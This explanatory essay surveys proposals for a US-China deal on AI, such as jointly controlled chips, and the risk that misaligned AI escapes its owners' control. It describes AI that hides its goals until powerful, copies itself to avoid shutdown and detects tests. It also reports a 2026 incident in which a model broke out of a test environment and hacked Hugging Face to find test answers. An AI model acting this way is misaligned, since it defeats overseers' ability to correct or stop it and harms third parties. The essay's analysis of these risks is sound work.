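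Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, explains how two governments that distrust each other could keep a deal on AI. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Companies would publish their research methods, which would help others catch up. The two countries would also limit economic growth, because if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in a decade. Other countries would share the benefits but have almost no vote.

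Alexander thinks China might accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States might refuse for the same reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing superintelligence for decades if necessary, would also require the United States to give up its lead.

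A deal could also make a later race worse. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, an intelligence explosion could go much faster than it would have before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this risk matters little to someone who already expects disaster, but a great deal to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion. To address this, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new computing power. For example, the United States might put its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that today. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a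 plan to change the ending*.

### Whether any human would be in control

All these arrangements depend on the AI obeying its owners. If it were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals they didn't intend, winning the race would give power to the AI, whether they were a coalition or a dictatorship.

Rendall and colleagues explain why the owners might not notice in time that their AI has the wrong goals. Training rewards an AI for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behavior. An AI with the wrong goals could behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue them openly. Its owners might then be unable to switch it off, since it could have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people to leave it running.

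Some of this evidence comes from existing models. Advanced models can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior. In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had asked it to do this. The incident shows that a capable model may break rules to complete a task, but not that the model was aiming to gain power.

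Experts disagree about how large the danger is and whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it took control. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI seriously threatens human survival or that it poses no threat. The newer incidents make the danger easier to take seriously, but they don't justify predicting that AI will turn on its owners or being very confident that it won't. A leader seeking domination would also take a larger risk than today's AI companies do, because it would need AI that could defeat other countries' armed forces.

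The choice of who holds the lead depends partly on how likely a race is to end in loss of control of the AI. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent. Suppose a government has an 80 percent chance of winning a race and the winner has a 50 percent chance of losing control. That government would have a 40 percent chance of ending up in charge, compared with an 85 percent chance of sharing control under Plan A. If the winner's risk of losing control were only 5 percent, the government's chance of ending up in charge would rise to 76 percent, and a government that cared much more about ruling alone might prefer to race.

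Solving alignment would make it matter more who holds the lead, since an AI that reliably obeyed its owner would also obey a tyrant who owned it. MacAskill therefore wants his project's rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The founders would still need a way to check for such loyalty, which is difficult when an AI can tell it is being tested.
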